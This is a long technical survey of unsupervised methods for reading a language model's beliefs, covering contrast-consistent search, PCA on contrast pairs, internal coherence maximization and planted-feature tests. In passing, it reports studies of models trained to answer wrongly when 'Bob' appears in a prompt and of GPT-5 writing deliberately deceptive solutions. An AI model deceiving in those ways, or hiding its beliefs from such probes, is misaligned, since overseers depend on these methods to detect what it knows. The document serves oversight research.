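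The debate also covers witnesses who report different facts that fit together, which corresponds to consistency between answers to different questions. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann say that coherence increases our confidence in a set of reports from independent, partially reliable sources, other things being equal. In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, they argue that no coherence ranking covering sets of every size can ensure that the more coherent set is always more credible, even with other things equal.

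A small calculation shows how such a ranking can fail. Two stories each contain three claims, and each story has a 10% chance of being entirely true. The table gives the chances of the other possibilities.

| | One claim false | Two claims false | All three false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 20% | 0% | 70% |
| Story B | 10% | 50% | 30% |

Three independent witnesses each report one of the three claims that make up a story. If each witness is ten times as likely to report a claim when it is true as when it is false, story A has a probability of 83% and story B 87%. If each witness is only twice as likely to do so, story A has a probability of 35% and story B 32%. Which story is more credible depends on how reliable the witnesses are, so no fixed measure of how well a story's claims fit together can always identify the more credible story. A score for how well a language model's answers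 fit together has the same problem, because the reliability of those answers is what we are trying to find out.

Olsson, in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, gives another proof, logically unrelated to theirs. He also describes an emerging consensus that coherence can't point toward the truth unless the sources are individually credible and collectively independent. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, notes that philosophers have taken these results to show that coherentism is untenable. For language models, the results imply only that an argument from agreement or consistency has to include evidence about where the answers come from, which the answers themselves can't supply.

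### Criteria for belief

Even if we found the variable that the views share, it might not be the model's belief. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued in 2023 that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has found the truth. They later proposed four criteria for treating an internal representation as belief-like. It should usually be right on subjects the model knows about (accuracy), obey rules such as those for negation (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity), and help determine what the model does (use).

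A simulated persona could largely meet the first three conditions, since its opinions might be accurate on familiar subjects, coherent, and represented in the same way whatever the topic. To test use, researchers have to intervene, for example by changing the activations that a probe reads and checking whether the model's behavior changes as it would if its belief had changed.

Such a test works better with a task whose answer depends on whether the flaw exists, whatever an engineer would think of the code. For example, the company could ask its model to predict what the program does when it receives a hostile input. If the company instead asked for the review that a typical engineer would give, the model would use its representation of the engineer's verdict, and changing that representation would change the review.

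## Probes trained for consistency between a statement and its negation

Contrast-consistent search trains a probe to meet only one of the four criteria for belief, coherence, and only for negation. Burns and colleagues record a language model's activations at the end of both completions in each contrast pair, then normalize the activations for each answer by subtracting their average.

If *x*⁺ and *x*⁻ are the resulting activations, the probe's two outputs are

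*p*⁺ = σ(θ·*x*⁺ + *b*) and *p*⁻ = σ(θ·*x*⁻ + *b*),

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss for the pair is

*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]².

The first term penalizes inconsistency and the second penalizes a lack of confidence. The table shows the loss for three pairs of outputs. The last column is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which the method uses as its probability that the answer is yes.

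| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 0.55 |

The second row is perfectly consistent but gives no answer, which is why the loss needs a confidence term. The confidence term isn't enough alone, because a probe could reduce it to zero by outputting 0 for every completion. In the third row, the probe rates both completions as probably true. The loss is high, but the method still answers "yes".

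Training adjusts θ and *b* to reduce the average loss over all pairs. Burns and colleagues train ten probes, each from different random weights, and keep the one with the lowest loss.

Burns and colleagues used the test labels to decide which of a probe's two classes meant "true", so its accuracy could never be below 50%. They also described a way to do this without labels. If the probe puts statements A and B in different classes, one of them is true and the other false. "A and B" must then be false, so the class that the probe assigns it to is the "false" class. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky and colleagues, 2023) later used conjunctions to remove the need for labels. This method requires the language model to represent compound statements correctly. If the probe had found a simulated engineer's opinions, the method would identify the class that the engineer considers true.

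### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues tested six language models, all from 2021 or earlier and far less capable than current ones. The ten datasets covered tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, choosing the ending of a story and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers compared the probe with each model's own answers, after adjusting the threshold so that each model gave both answers equally often. They also trained a linear probe with labels to estimate the best accuracy such a probe could reach.

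| Model | Model's own answers | Contrast-consistent search | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The average leaves out the sixth model, T0, because its developers trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Nearly two-thirds of the average gain over the models' own answers came from T5. The probe was also less sensitive to prompt wording. Its accuracy had an average standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for the models' own answers.

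Two further tests suggested that the probe wasn't just learning a quirk of one dataset or copying the model's output. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets, about the same as probes trained separately on each one. In another test, Burns and colleagues put the proposed answer in the middle of the prompt, so that DeBERTa's output at the end should carry little information about whether the answer was right. On Amazon reviews, the probe was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 71.6% for answers derived from that output.

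*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with absurd answers to unrelated questions, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result is the most relevant to a model that says something other than what it believes, but the evidence is weak. As *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge* points out, the misleading prompts had little effect on the other five models, so they barely tested the probe's robustness.

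Even for UnifiedQA, prompts that began with correct answers had a similar effect, so the model may have done worse because the input was unusual, not because it was imitating false answers. The probe stayed accurate when it read activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the question, but its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% when it read them from the decoder, which produces the answer.

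### What the contrast pairs contribute

Researchers soon questioned how much the consistency loss contributed to these results. Burns and colleagues had themselves tried a simpler method, which subtracts the "No" activations from the "Yes" activations in each pair and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the differences vary most. The method labels each pair "yes" or "no" depending on which side of zero it falls along that direction. Its average accuracy was 70.1%. Another method, which looks for a direction that splits the differences into two clusters, reached 70.2%.

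Emmons (2023) calculated in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* that the two methods reach 97% and 98% of the accuracy of contrast-consistent search, using slightly lower figures from an earlier version of the paper. These percentages slightly overstate how well the methods do, because guessing would be right half the time. They recover about 91% and 93% of the improvement over guessing. Emmons concluded that the contrast pairs account for almost all of the performance, since standard methods can find the relevant direction once the pairs exist.

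PCA on contrast pairs also rewards consistency, though it has no explicit term for it. Let *x* and *y* be the scores that a direction gives to the "Yes" and "No" completions, with each set of scores averaging zero. PCA picks the direction that maximizes the average of

(*x* − *y*)² = *x*² + *y*² − 2*xy*.

The first two terms are larger when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence, and the last is larger when the scores have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. A pair with scores of 1 and −1 contributes 4, a pair with scores of 1 and 1 contributes nothing, and a pair with scores of 0.1 and −0.1 contributes 0.04. Emmons's comparison therefore shows that this loss is unnecessary on these datasets, but it doesn't show that consistency is irrelevant.

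In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each term of the loss in turn. They used the language model Llama 2 7B and five datasets on which the full method worked well. Average accuracy was 95.6% with both terms, 93.8% with only the confidence term and 65.4% with only the consistency term. The confidence term didn't fail in the way described above, because their probes had no offset *b* and the activations averaged zero, so a probe couldn't output 0 for everything.

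They explain the result by how much the activations vary in different directions. If the activations hardly vary along a direction, every output is close to 0.5, so the two outputs for each pair sum to about one whether or not the direction tracks truth. The confidence term pushes the probe toward directions with more variation. In contrast pairs, the direction that separates the two halves is usually among those with the most variation.

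High variation alone isn't a reliable guide. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the period after the answer, instead of at the answer itself, PCA did little better than guessing on three datasets:

| Dataset | PCA on pair differences | Contrast-consistent search (median of 30 runs) | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 56% | 92% | 93% |
| Cities and countries | 51% | 98% | 99% |
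| Amazon reviews | 53% | 93% | 93% |

The last column shows their own method, which looks for directions where the two scores in each pair nearly cancel, relative to how much scores vary. It solves for these directions exactly, so the result doesn't depend on random starting weights. It generally matched contrast-consistent search but didn't beat it. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, by Fry, Fallows and colleagues, also replaced the loss. One setting of their version produced nearly the same probe, and another gave a tentative improvement in accuracy.

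The original method is unreliable on some datasets. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, Schouten and Bloem got accuracies from 49% to 90% by changing only the starting weights. Their own method ranks directions by relative consistency, and on such datasets several directions had similar rankings. Researchers can use this pattern, without labels, as a warning that the original method may be unreliable. But a single dominant direction could still represent something other than truth.

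One of the unreliable datasets was COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event. The top-ranked direction was right on only 53% of questions. Schouten and Bloem examined the most extreme scores and found that this direction tracked whether an answer described something good or bad. For example, "His guests went hungry" and "His guests were gracious" had scores at opposite ends. The second-ranked direction was right on 70% of questions, slightly better than the best of the 30 runs of contrast-consistent search. No one had planted the sentiment feature in the data; the pairs already differed in sentiment as well as truth, and sentiment was more prominent.

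Truth may also be less prominent when one answer is rare. Burns and colleagues used labels to balance the two answers in every dataset in their original experiments. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that the method can fail on unbalanced datasets, which matters to a company looking for rare flaws.

One reason may be the normalization step. Suppose true completions have a value of 1 along some direction and false ones have a value of −1. If half of the programs are flawed, the values for completions that assert a flaw have an average of 0, and subtracting it changes nothing. If 10% are flawed, the average is −0.8, and subtracting it leaves values of 1.8 for the flawed programs and −0.2 for the sound ones. The variance falls from 1 to 0.36, and 90% of the pairs end up close to zero, where a probe can't easily produce confident outputs.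 A property that divides the pairs evenly, such as whether a completion matches an opinion the user has stated, could then stand out more than truth.

### Many probes with similar accuracy

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, compared trained probes with probes that had random weights. On some easy datasets, the random probes averaged 75% accuracy. They can score this high because the evaluation reverses the answers of any probe that scores below 50%, and because the property that separates true from false completions affects many directions. Trained probes still did much better. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% cuts the error rate to a fifth.

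Roger then trained a series of probes on UnifiedQA, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. Ruling out the first probe's direction lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%, and accuracy declined slightly over 20 probes. Combinations of these probes often worked too. Roger therefore estimated that picking out the direction that represents the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits of information, many more than Burns had suggested.

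Burns replied that the 20 probes might all sort the questions in the same way. For example, if every true statement had activations (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one (−1, −1, …, −1), a probe that used only the first number and a probe that used only the second would be at right angles but would always give the same answers. The 20 probes would then all measure the same variable, and their agreement would be no better evidence than the result of a single probe.

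We can't tell from the probes' accuracy whether this is the case, because error rates don't determine how often classifiers disagree. Roger also found that removing a single direction, the one from the average false statement to the average true one, left both contrast-consistent search and probes trained with labels no better than guessing. Burns took this as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature. But a commenter showed that the same can happen in artificial data with two separate features that both predict the label. Comparing the probes' answers question by question would be a more direct test.

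The probes were also less consistent than their accuracy suggests. A probe that outputs 0.4 for everything has a loss of 0.2, and the trained probes sometimes had a higher loss than that on new questions. They often rated both completions true or both false, as in the third row of the first table, but usually gave a higher probability to the right one, so the final answer could be correct even though the outputs were inconsistent. Burns considered the loss on new questions less important than accuracy, because a method that needs no labels can be trained on the questions of interest.

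Adding a short phrase such as "Mark for this question:" to the end of the prompt greatly reduced the accuracy of consistency probes on GPT-J's last layer. A probe trained with labels showed no such drop, so the activations still contained the information, but training without labels no longer found it. Consistency probes that read activations eight layers earlier were less affected. Roger suggests that the last layer mainly holds what the model needs to predict the next word, which may have little to do with whether the preceding statement is true.

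### Adding more constraints

If too many features satisfy a rule about negation, adding other rules might exclude some of them. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI tried this with VINC-S, a method it developed in 2023 and published in 2024. The method chooses a direction using a weighted sum of four goals. Scores should vary widely between statements, stay nearly the same across paraphrases of a statement, and move in opposite directions for a statement and its negation. An optional fourth goal is to separate true from false examples in a small labeled set. As with PCA, a single calculation finds the best direction, so the method needs no random starting weights.

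EleutherAI tested VINC-S on 12 models trained to answer truthfully when the prompt contains "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". It trained the probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, then tested whether they could identify true answers to harder questions with "Bob" in the prompt. Averaged over all layers, VINC-S had an AUROC of 0.648 with its best settings. A probe using only the labeled examples reached 0.63, and the combination of variation and negation consistency, which is equivalent to PCA on contrast pairs, reached 0.611.

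Rewarding negation consistency made results worse when averaged over layers, and the best settings all gave it no weight and rewarded variation. Paraphrase agreement "might be slightly useful", in EleutherAI's words, but the differences were small, and the group considered the experimental side of the project largely unsuccessful. One weakness of the test is that the probes read activations at a position where the models hadn't learned to behave differently for Alice and Bob. Still, we would expect the benefit to be small, since paraphrases expose only errors that depend on wording.

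*Does It Know?* adds a third class, "uncertain", to contrast-consistent search. Using this class to filter out low-confidence answers improved accuracy across several models and tasks. That accuracy is measured only on the remaining answers, so the probe doesn't necessarily get more questions right. For example, if a probe answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the filter removes 20 answers, 8 of them correct, accuracy rises from 80% to 90% while the number of correct answers falls to 72. Filtering is useful when errors come with low confidence, but it wouldn't remove a false belief that the model represents confidently.

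Compound sentences have so far been more useful for choosing a label or testing a probe than for improving accuracy. In a test on Llama 2 70B, probes were trained on single answers to questions that people often get wrong. They correctly classified about 76% of other single answers and 75% of pairs joined by "and", but only 64% of pairs joined by "or". On the "or" pairs, random probes scored 56% and a probe trained with labels scored 97%. The trained probes' low score without labels may partly reflect the ambiguity of "or", which can include or exclude the case where both answers are correct. The training loss had no rule for compound sentences, so the test doesn't show whether such a rule would help.

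In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) extend the consistency check to sentences that contain "not". They complete both a statement and its opposite with "Yes" and "No", then measure whether accepting one goes with rejecting the other. They tested 16 models on pairs of harmful and safe statements. Some pairs differed only by "not", and others used different wording. In the larger models, replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed the two consistency measures by 0.27 and 0.32 on average. Switching between the two kinds of pairs changed them by only 0.03 and 0.07.

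The measures therefore respond to the meaning of "not". But Sadiekh and colleagues say they aim to check consistency, not to improve accuracy. In their illustrative examples, a model that always favors harmful statements scores about as well as one that always favors safe ones. Because the labels are "harmful" and "safe", a probe could also do well by tracking which statements are socially acceptable.

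Negation can help separate features that look identical in simpler data. Schouten and Bloem tested Llama 2 on statements about cities and found one direction for whether a statement is true and another for whether it would be true without its "not". These two properties always match in statements without a "not", so researchers couldn't distinguish the directions using only such statements. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) changes the normalization instead of adding a rule, because the most prominent feature may not be knowledge.

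### What withheld labels can show

In all these experiments, the researchers had the correct answers and withheld most or all of them from the probe during training. High accuracy shows that the model's activations contain information about the answers, and that a method can find it with little or no labeled data. The original results are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the researchers used labels to balance the questions and to decide which class was "true".

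A probe can be more accurate than a model's own answers even if the model wasn't lying, as Liu and colleagues found. Burns and colleagues raised the average accuracy of models' own answers from 62.8% to 67.2% just by shifting the threshold for those answers, which doesn't reveal any hidden knowledge. Contrast-consistent search added another 4 points, slightly less than the 4.4 points from the new threshold.

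Benchmarks also consist mostly of questions that people can answer, where the truth, a typical person's verdict and the model's belief usually coincide. If the company tested probes on programs that its engineers had labeled, and the model's beliefs matched 85% of those labels, a probe that read the beliefs perfectly would score only 85%. A probe that tracked the engineers' verdicts would score 100%, so the company would choose the wrong probe if it chose by accuracy.

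To test whether a probe detects belief, researchers need questions on which they have other evidence about what the model knows. *Does It Know?* includes a set of true and altered facts from dated news articles. Researchers can use the dates to select events that happened after a model's training data ends, so the model can't have learned about them. If a probe still confidently separated the true reports from the altered ones, it would have to be using something like how plausible they sound, which would count against the claim that it detects what the model knows.

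## Labels chosen to predict one another

Contrast-consistent search compares each statement only with its own negation, while internal coherence maximization (ICM) also relates different questions to one another. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) search for true-or-false labels for unlabeled claims, choosing labels that a language model finds easy to predict from each other. They then put the labeled claims in the model's prompt as examples, or train the model on them, and test it on new claims. Most of their experiments use base models rather than assistants.

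To score a set of labels, the algorithm takes each claim in turn, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the remaining label. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the set's mutual predictability, *P*. The algorithm also counts contradictions, *I*, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both marked true. The score is

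*U* = α*P* − *I*,

where α, usually 50 at first, sets the weight of predictability against consistency.

### A four-claim example

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. The first is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the second is the reverse. The third is that hacking unit tests (cheating on a program's automatic checks) is more harmless than writing correct code, and the fourth is the reverse. Exactly one claim in each pair should be true. The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the score works.

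| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the other three | Mutual predictability | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 90% | −0.42 | 0 |
| True, false, true, false | 80% | −0.89 | 0 |
| True, false, false, true | 30% | −4.82 | 0 |
| True, true, true, true | 95% | −0.21 | 2 |

The first row is correct, and the third mixes correct and incorrect labels, which predict one another badly. The second row reverses every label in the first and is also coherent, but it is less probable because the model has learned what "harmless" and "true" mean. ICM therefore relies on the wording of the prompt to distinguish the correct labels from their reverse.

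The last row has the highest predictability. Language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts, so after three "true" labels they assign a high probability to another, regardless of the claim. The logical constraint is meant to rule out this labeling, but the penalty can be too small. With α at 50, the last row still scores higher than the first (−14.3 versus −21.1), even after losing 4 points for its contradictions (the formula counts each pair in both orders). Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so they added a step that repairs them directly.

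### The search

Even 100 claims have about 10³⁰ possible sets of labels, so ICM can't try them all. It uses a search inspired by simulated annealing, which accepts some changes for the worse early on and fewer later. It starts by giving random labels to about eight claims. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the model's most probable label given the current labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and keeps it with probability exp(−Δ/*T*) if the score falls by Δ. The "temperature" *T* starts at 10 and gradually falls, so the chance of accepting a 5-point drop is 61% at the first step and about 2% at step 1,000.

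A repair can change an old label when a new one contradicts it. Suppose the set includes "5 + 5 = 8", wrongly labeled true, and the search then labels "5 + 5 = 10" true as well. The algorithm compares the consistent ways to label the two claims and keeps the one with the best score. In one test, Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, and accuracy on new claims fell only moderately.

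### Results on four tasks

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other tasks. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. The GSM8K task is to judge whether a solution to a word problem is correct, and the Alpaca task is to pick the more helpful and harmless of two responses. The last task is to identify which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table shows accuracy on new examples, where guessing would score about 50%.

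| Task | No examples | Contrast-consistent search | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Author's gender | about 65% | — | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The reference labels are the correct answers, except on Alpaca, where each label comes from a single human annotator. In the Alpaca test, the majority verdict of four people counts as correct, so the test measures agreement with human preferences.

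The blog posts provide some evidence against the worry that such methods find only human opinion. Five people who tried the task were right 60% of the time, so labels that simulated their verdicts could not have led to 80% accuracy. TruthfulQA seems to provide only limited evidence against this worry. A model that repeated popular beliefs would do badly on it, but one that simulated a well-informed writer would do well, since the web also contains many corrections of popular misconceptions. Neither test covers questions on which the best-informed people are wrong.

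ICM can't find a concept that the model doesn't already connect with the question. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. They asked Llama 70B only which of two poems was better, and ICM's labels matched that preference no better than chance. If the company with the suspect program asked which programs were "flawed", ICM would likewise return whatever distinction the model most readily connects with that word.

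### Training a reward model

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model, which scores an assistant's responses during reinforcement learning. Production examples are too long to fit many into one prompt, so they used a variant that divides the data into parts, trains the model on all but one part, and relabels the part left out. With 5,000 pairs of responses and no human labels, a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 79% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. One trained on 5,000 human labels had a higher average. On the two hardest parts of the test, it reached 66% while most of the others were close to chance.

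They then trained an assistant with each reward model and graded the responses with a production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus. The two assistants scored about the same overall, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

In the paper's first version, Wen and colleagues reported more favorable results from weaker models. A reward model trained with ICM scored 75.0% on RewardBench, against 72.2% for one trained with human labels, and the assistant trained with the ICM reward model won 60% of direct comparisons. ICM's RewardBench scores rose with model size, so the less favorable result with the newer model doesn't mean that ICM gets worse as models improve. But the stronger model learned something about difficult cases from human labels that it did not learn from its own.

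### Simpler methods that do nearly as well

Fabien Roger, a coauthor of the paper, tried the same idea on linear probes, searching for labels that a probe could predict on held-out examples after training on the rest. With 100 unlabeled training inputs and activations from Llama 2 13B, the method recovered nearly all the benefit of training with labels on several standard datasets, but it failed on one about news topics. Roger scored each probe in whichever direction gave the higher AUROC, so the test didn't address label-flip ambiguity.

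*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Roger also worked on, found that contrast-consistent search did about as well as this probe. They attribute this to both methods looking for a wide gap between two groups of activations. Labels are easy to predict from one another when such a gap separates them, and the confidence term in contrast-consistent search also rewards a wide gap. Neither reward depends on whether the groups are the true and false statements.

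Shrivastava and colleagues also tested which parts of ICM matter when a model labels text. In bootstrapping, the model repeatedly labels some claims and then sees those labels as examples while it labels others, without explicitly maximizing mutual predictability. The table shows how much of the gap between using no examples and using correct labels each method closed.

| Method | As examples in the prompt | After training |
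|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with logical consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Random labels contain no information about the answers, so their benefit must come from showing the model what the task and expected answers look like. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought accuracy to within a percentage point of what prompts with correct labels achieved. A high Alpaca score is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right labels. The original prompts also ended in a stray space, after which the Llama models tended to predict a number, and this may have lowered the starting scores. On the blog posts, Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% with no examples, compared with the 65% that Wen and colleagues reported.

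They found a more serious problem with TruthfulQA. In the original experiments, the consistency rule gave two answers to a question the same label if their correct labels matched and opposite labels otherwise, which leaks information about the correct labels. For example, one question is about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The rule gives these four answers the same label, so they must be all true or all false. A model that can identify London as a capital can then reject all four, even if it can't confidently classify Saint Petersburg.

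When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, its labels reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46% before it had labeled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, accuracy rose to 65% and fell back to 60%. Someone without correct labels to check against wouldn't know when to stop the search. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were right, and other researchers reported similar trouble. However, one of the paper's coauthors had reproduced the original findings with separate code and a different model, and two other groups have since used ICM successfully.

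The simpler methods also have limits. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or fell to near chance. The datasets were also favorable, with roughly balanced labels and no feature more prominent than truth. Canavan and colleagues found that bootstrapped labels do worse without these conditions.

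### The same search can find a group's opinions

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to label opinions instead of facts. They described a group in the prompt, such as the people of a country or the supporters of a US political party, and let the algorithm label survey questions as that group would answer them. They then gave Llama 3.1 70B these labels as examples and tested how well it predicted the group's answers to new questions. The model was right 71.7% of the time for countries and 81.9% for political groups. With the groups' real answers as examples, it was right 71.2% and 81.0% of the time.

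The method worked for both Democrats and Republicans, whose opinions often conflict. Each group's answers are coherent enough for the search to find, and the description in the prompt determines which set it looks for. If the prompt doesn't name a group, the model may follow the group whose opinions it most readily associates with the question. The method brought no significant gain for some groups, including political independents and people in Nigeria and Russia.

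Moral questions raise a similar problem because the benchmarks record opinions. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, found that ICM labels matched at least 81% of a sample of crowdsourced moral judgments on each of four models. This shows that the models can reproduce common moral opinions, but not that those opinions are correct.

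### Coherence as a short description

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the whole set. A set with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to describe, so the most coherent set has the shortest description.

This set can differ from the one we would get by asking each question separately. In the paper's example, a model predicts which sauces a person uses and assigns a 30% chance to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. It splits the other 70% equally among the four pairs that combine mustard or another sauce on burgers with ketchup or another sauce on fries. Mayonnaise is the least likely answer for either food alone, at 30% against 35% for each alternative, but mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair, at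 30% against 17.5% for each of the others.

ICM's score differs slightly because it predicts each label from all the others, not just the earlier ones. Suppose a model is certain that two claims have the same label and gives a 99% chance to both being true. Labeling both true takes about 0.01 bits, and labeling both false takes about 6.6. But mutual predictability is perfect in both cases, because each label is certain once the other is known. Qiu and colleagues expect the two measures to favor similar answers when there are many questions that depend only weakly on one another.

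Their guarantee applies to a learner who has *N* randomly chosen labeled questions and picks a set of answers that balances accuracy on those questions against a short description. With probability 1 − δ, the learner's accuracy over all the questions is at least

1 − √[(2*G* + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / *N*],

where *G* is twice the number of bits needed to describe the correct answers, plus 1.44. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, and the model gives each correct answer a 99% probability once it has seen the earlier ones. The correct answers then take 14.5 bits. For δ = 0.05, 1,000 labels guarantee 74% accuracy and 100 labels guarantee only 17%, which is useless for yes-or-no questions. With no labels, there is no guarantee.

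Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximizing coherence alone can achieve the same thing, because pretraining already supplies something like labeled data. They argue for this informally but don't prove it. They do prove that, among methods that favor short descriptions, using the model closest to the distribution that generated the data gives the highest lower bound on worst-case accuracy. They caution that a method with the highest lower bound may still do worse than others in practice.

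### Truth or fit to the training data

In this theory, an answer is correct if it matches the distribution that generated the data. Qiu and colleagues treat a pretrained language model as the best available approximation to that distribution. But if people make the same mistake throughout the training data, a model that fits the data better makes the mistaken answers easier to describe.

Small differences in probability add up over many questions. Suppose the company asks about 100 programs and, given the other verdicts in the same set, its model assigns an average probability of 95% to each of the engineers' verdicts and 85% to each correct one. The engineers' verdicts take 7.4 bits to describe and the correct ones take 23.4. This makes the engineers' set about 68,000 times as probable, so a search for coherence will almost certainly return it. If the percentages were reversed, the search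 would be just as likely to return the correct set.

Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining makes most sets of answers that are coherent but false improbable, because they conflict with so much of the training data. They acknowledge that the method requires the correct answers to be more coherent than a typical set drawn from the model. Otherwise, it may settle on a set that is coherent but false. Checking whether this requirement is met would take knowing the correct answers.

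One of their experiments suggests that coherence can expose deception. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to advanced mathematics problems, along with deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A much weaker model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when given them one at a time. But honest solutions to related problems raised one another's probabilities more than deceptive ones did. GPT-5 was told to write the wrong solutions, so the result may not extend to a model that deceives without being told to or one that makes honest mistakes.

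In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly revise its answers to 12 science questions and 4 emotional ones, each time in light of its other answers. The science answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until an explanation of photosynthesis read like spiritual advice. Two similar setups gave less consistent results. The experiment shows how a search for coherence can draw unrelated answers toward a single persona, though it measured the answers' style and not their accuracy.

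### Can the labels count as independent views?

The algorithm chose each label partly because the others predicted it, so the labels are not conditionally independent. A thousand labels that fit together therefore provide less evidence than a thousand independent labels would, just as matching witness statements are weaker evidence if the witnesses read one another's accounts and revised their own to agree.

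An experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that the errors in ICM labels also match the model's own. They added random errors to correct labels until these were exactly as accurate as ICM's. The ICM labels worked better as examples in the prompt. Mahbub and colleagues did a similar test on survey questions and found a difference of about 8 points. A likely reason is that ICM's mistakes follow the model's understanding of the task, so they don't confuse it as random mistakes would. The same model would then tend to repeat those mistakes in a second answer, so agreement between that answer and the ICM labels would be weak evidence that the labels were right.

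Running the search again from different random labels tests only whether the search is stable, though disagreement between runs would still be informative. If one run's final labels were 75% accurate and another's were 46% accurate, as at the two stages of the failed Alpaca run, the two runs would disagree on at least 29% of the claims, and the company could see this without knowing which labels were correct. But if both runs ended with the engineers' verdicts, they would agree perfectly.

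## Experiments that plant a feature other than truth

Researchers can test what an unsupervised method tracks by adding a randomly assigned feature to the questions, so that the feature is unrelated to the correct answers. They then compare the method's answers with both the correct answers and the planted feature. A probe that tracks truth perfectly will match the correct answers on 100% of questions and the planted feature on about 50%. These figures are reversed for a probe that tracks the planted feature perfectly.

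After proving that the consistency loss doesn't favor truth, Farquhar and colleagues used this design to see which feature training finds. They worked with three language models, all much weaker than current ones: Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5 (11 billion), and a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions. They tested contrast-consistent search, PCA, and k-means, which sorts the differences between paired activations into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported all the results, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the probe with the lowest loss.

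### Banana and Shed

The simplest experiment used movie reviews. Each review appeared in two prompts, one ending by calling its sentiment "positive" and the other "negative", which made a contrast pair. Farquhar and colleagues then added the word "Banana" to the end of half the pairs and "Shed" to the other half. Without these words, all three methods classified Chinchilla's activations by sentiment with high accuracy. Adding them reduced that accuracy to 50%. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the reviews by the added word, and many of the contrast-consistent probes did so perfectly.

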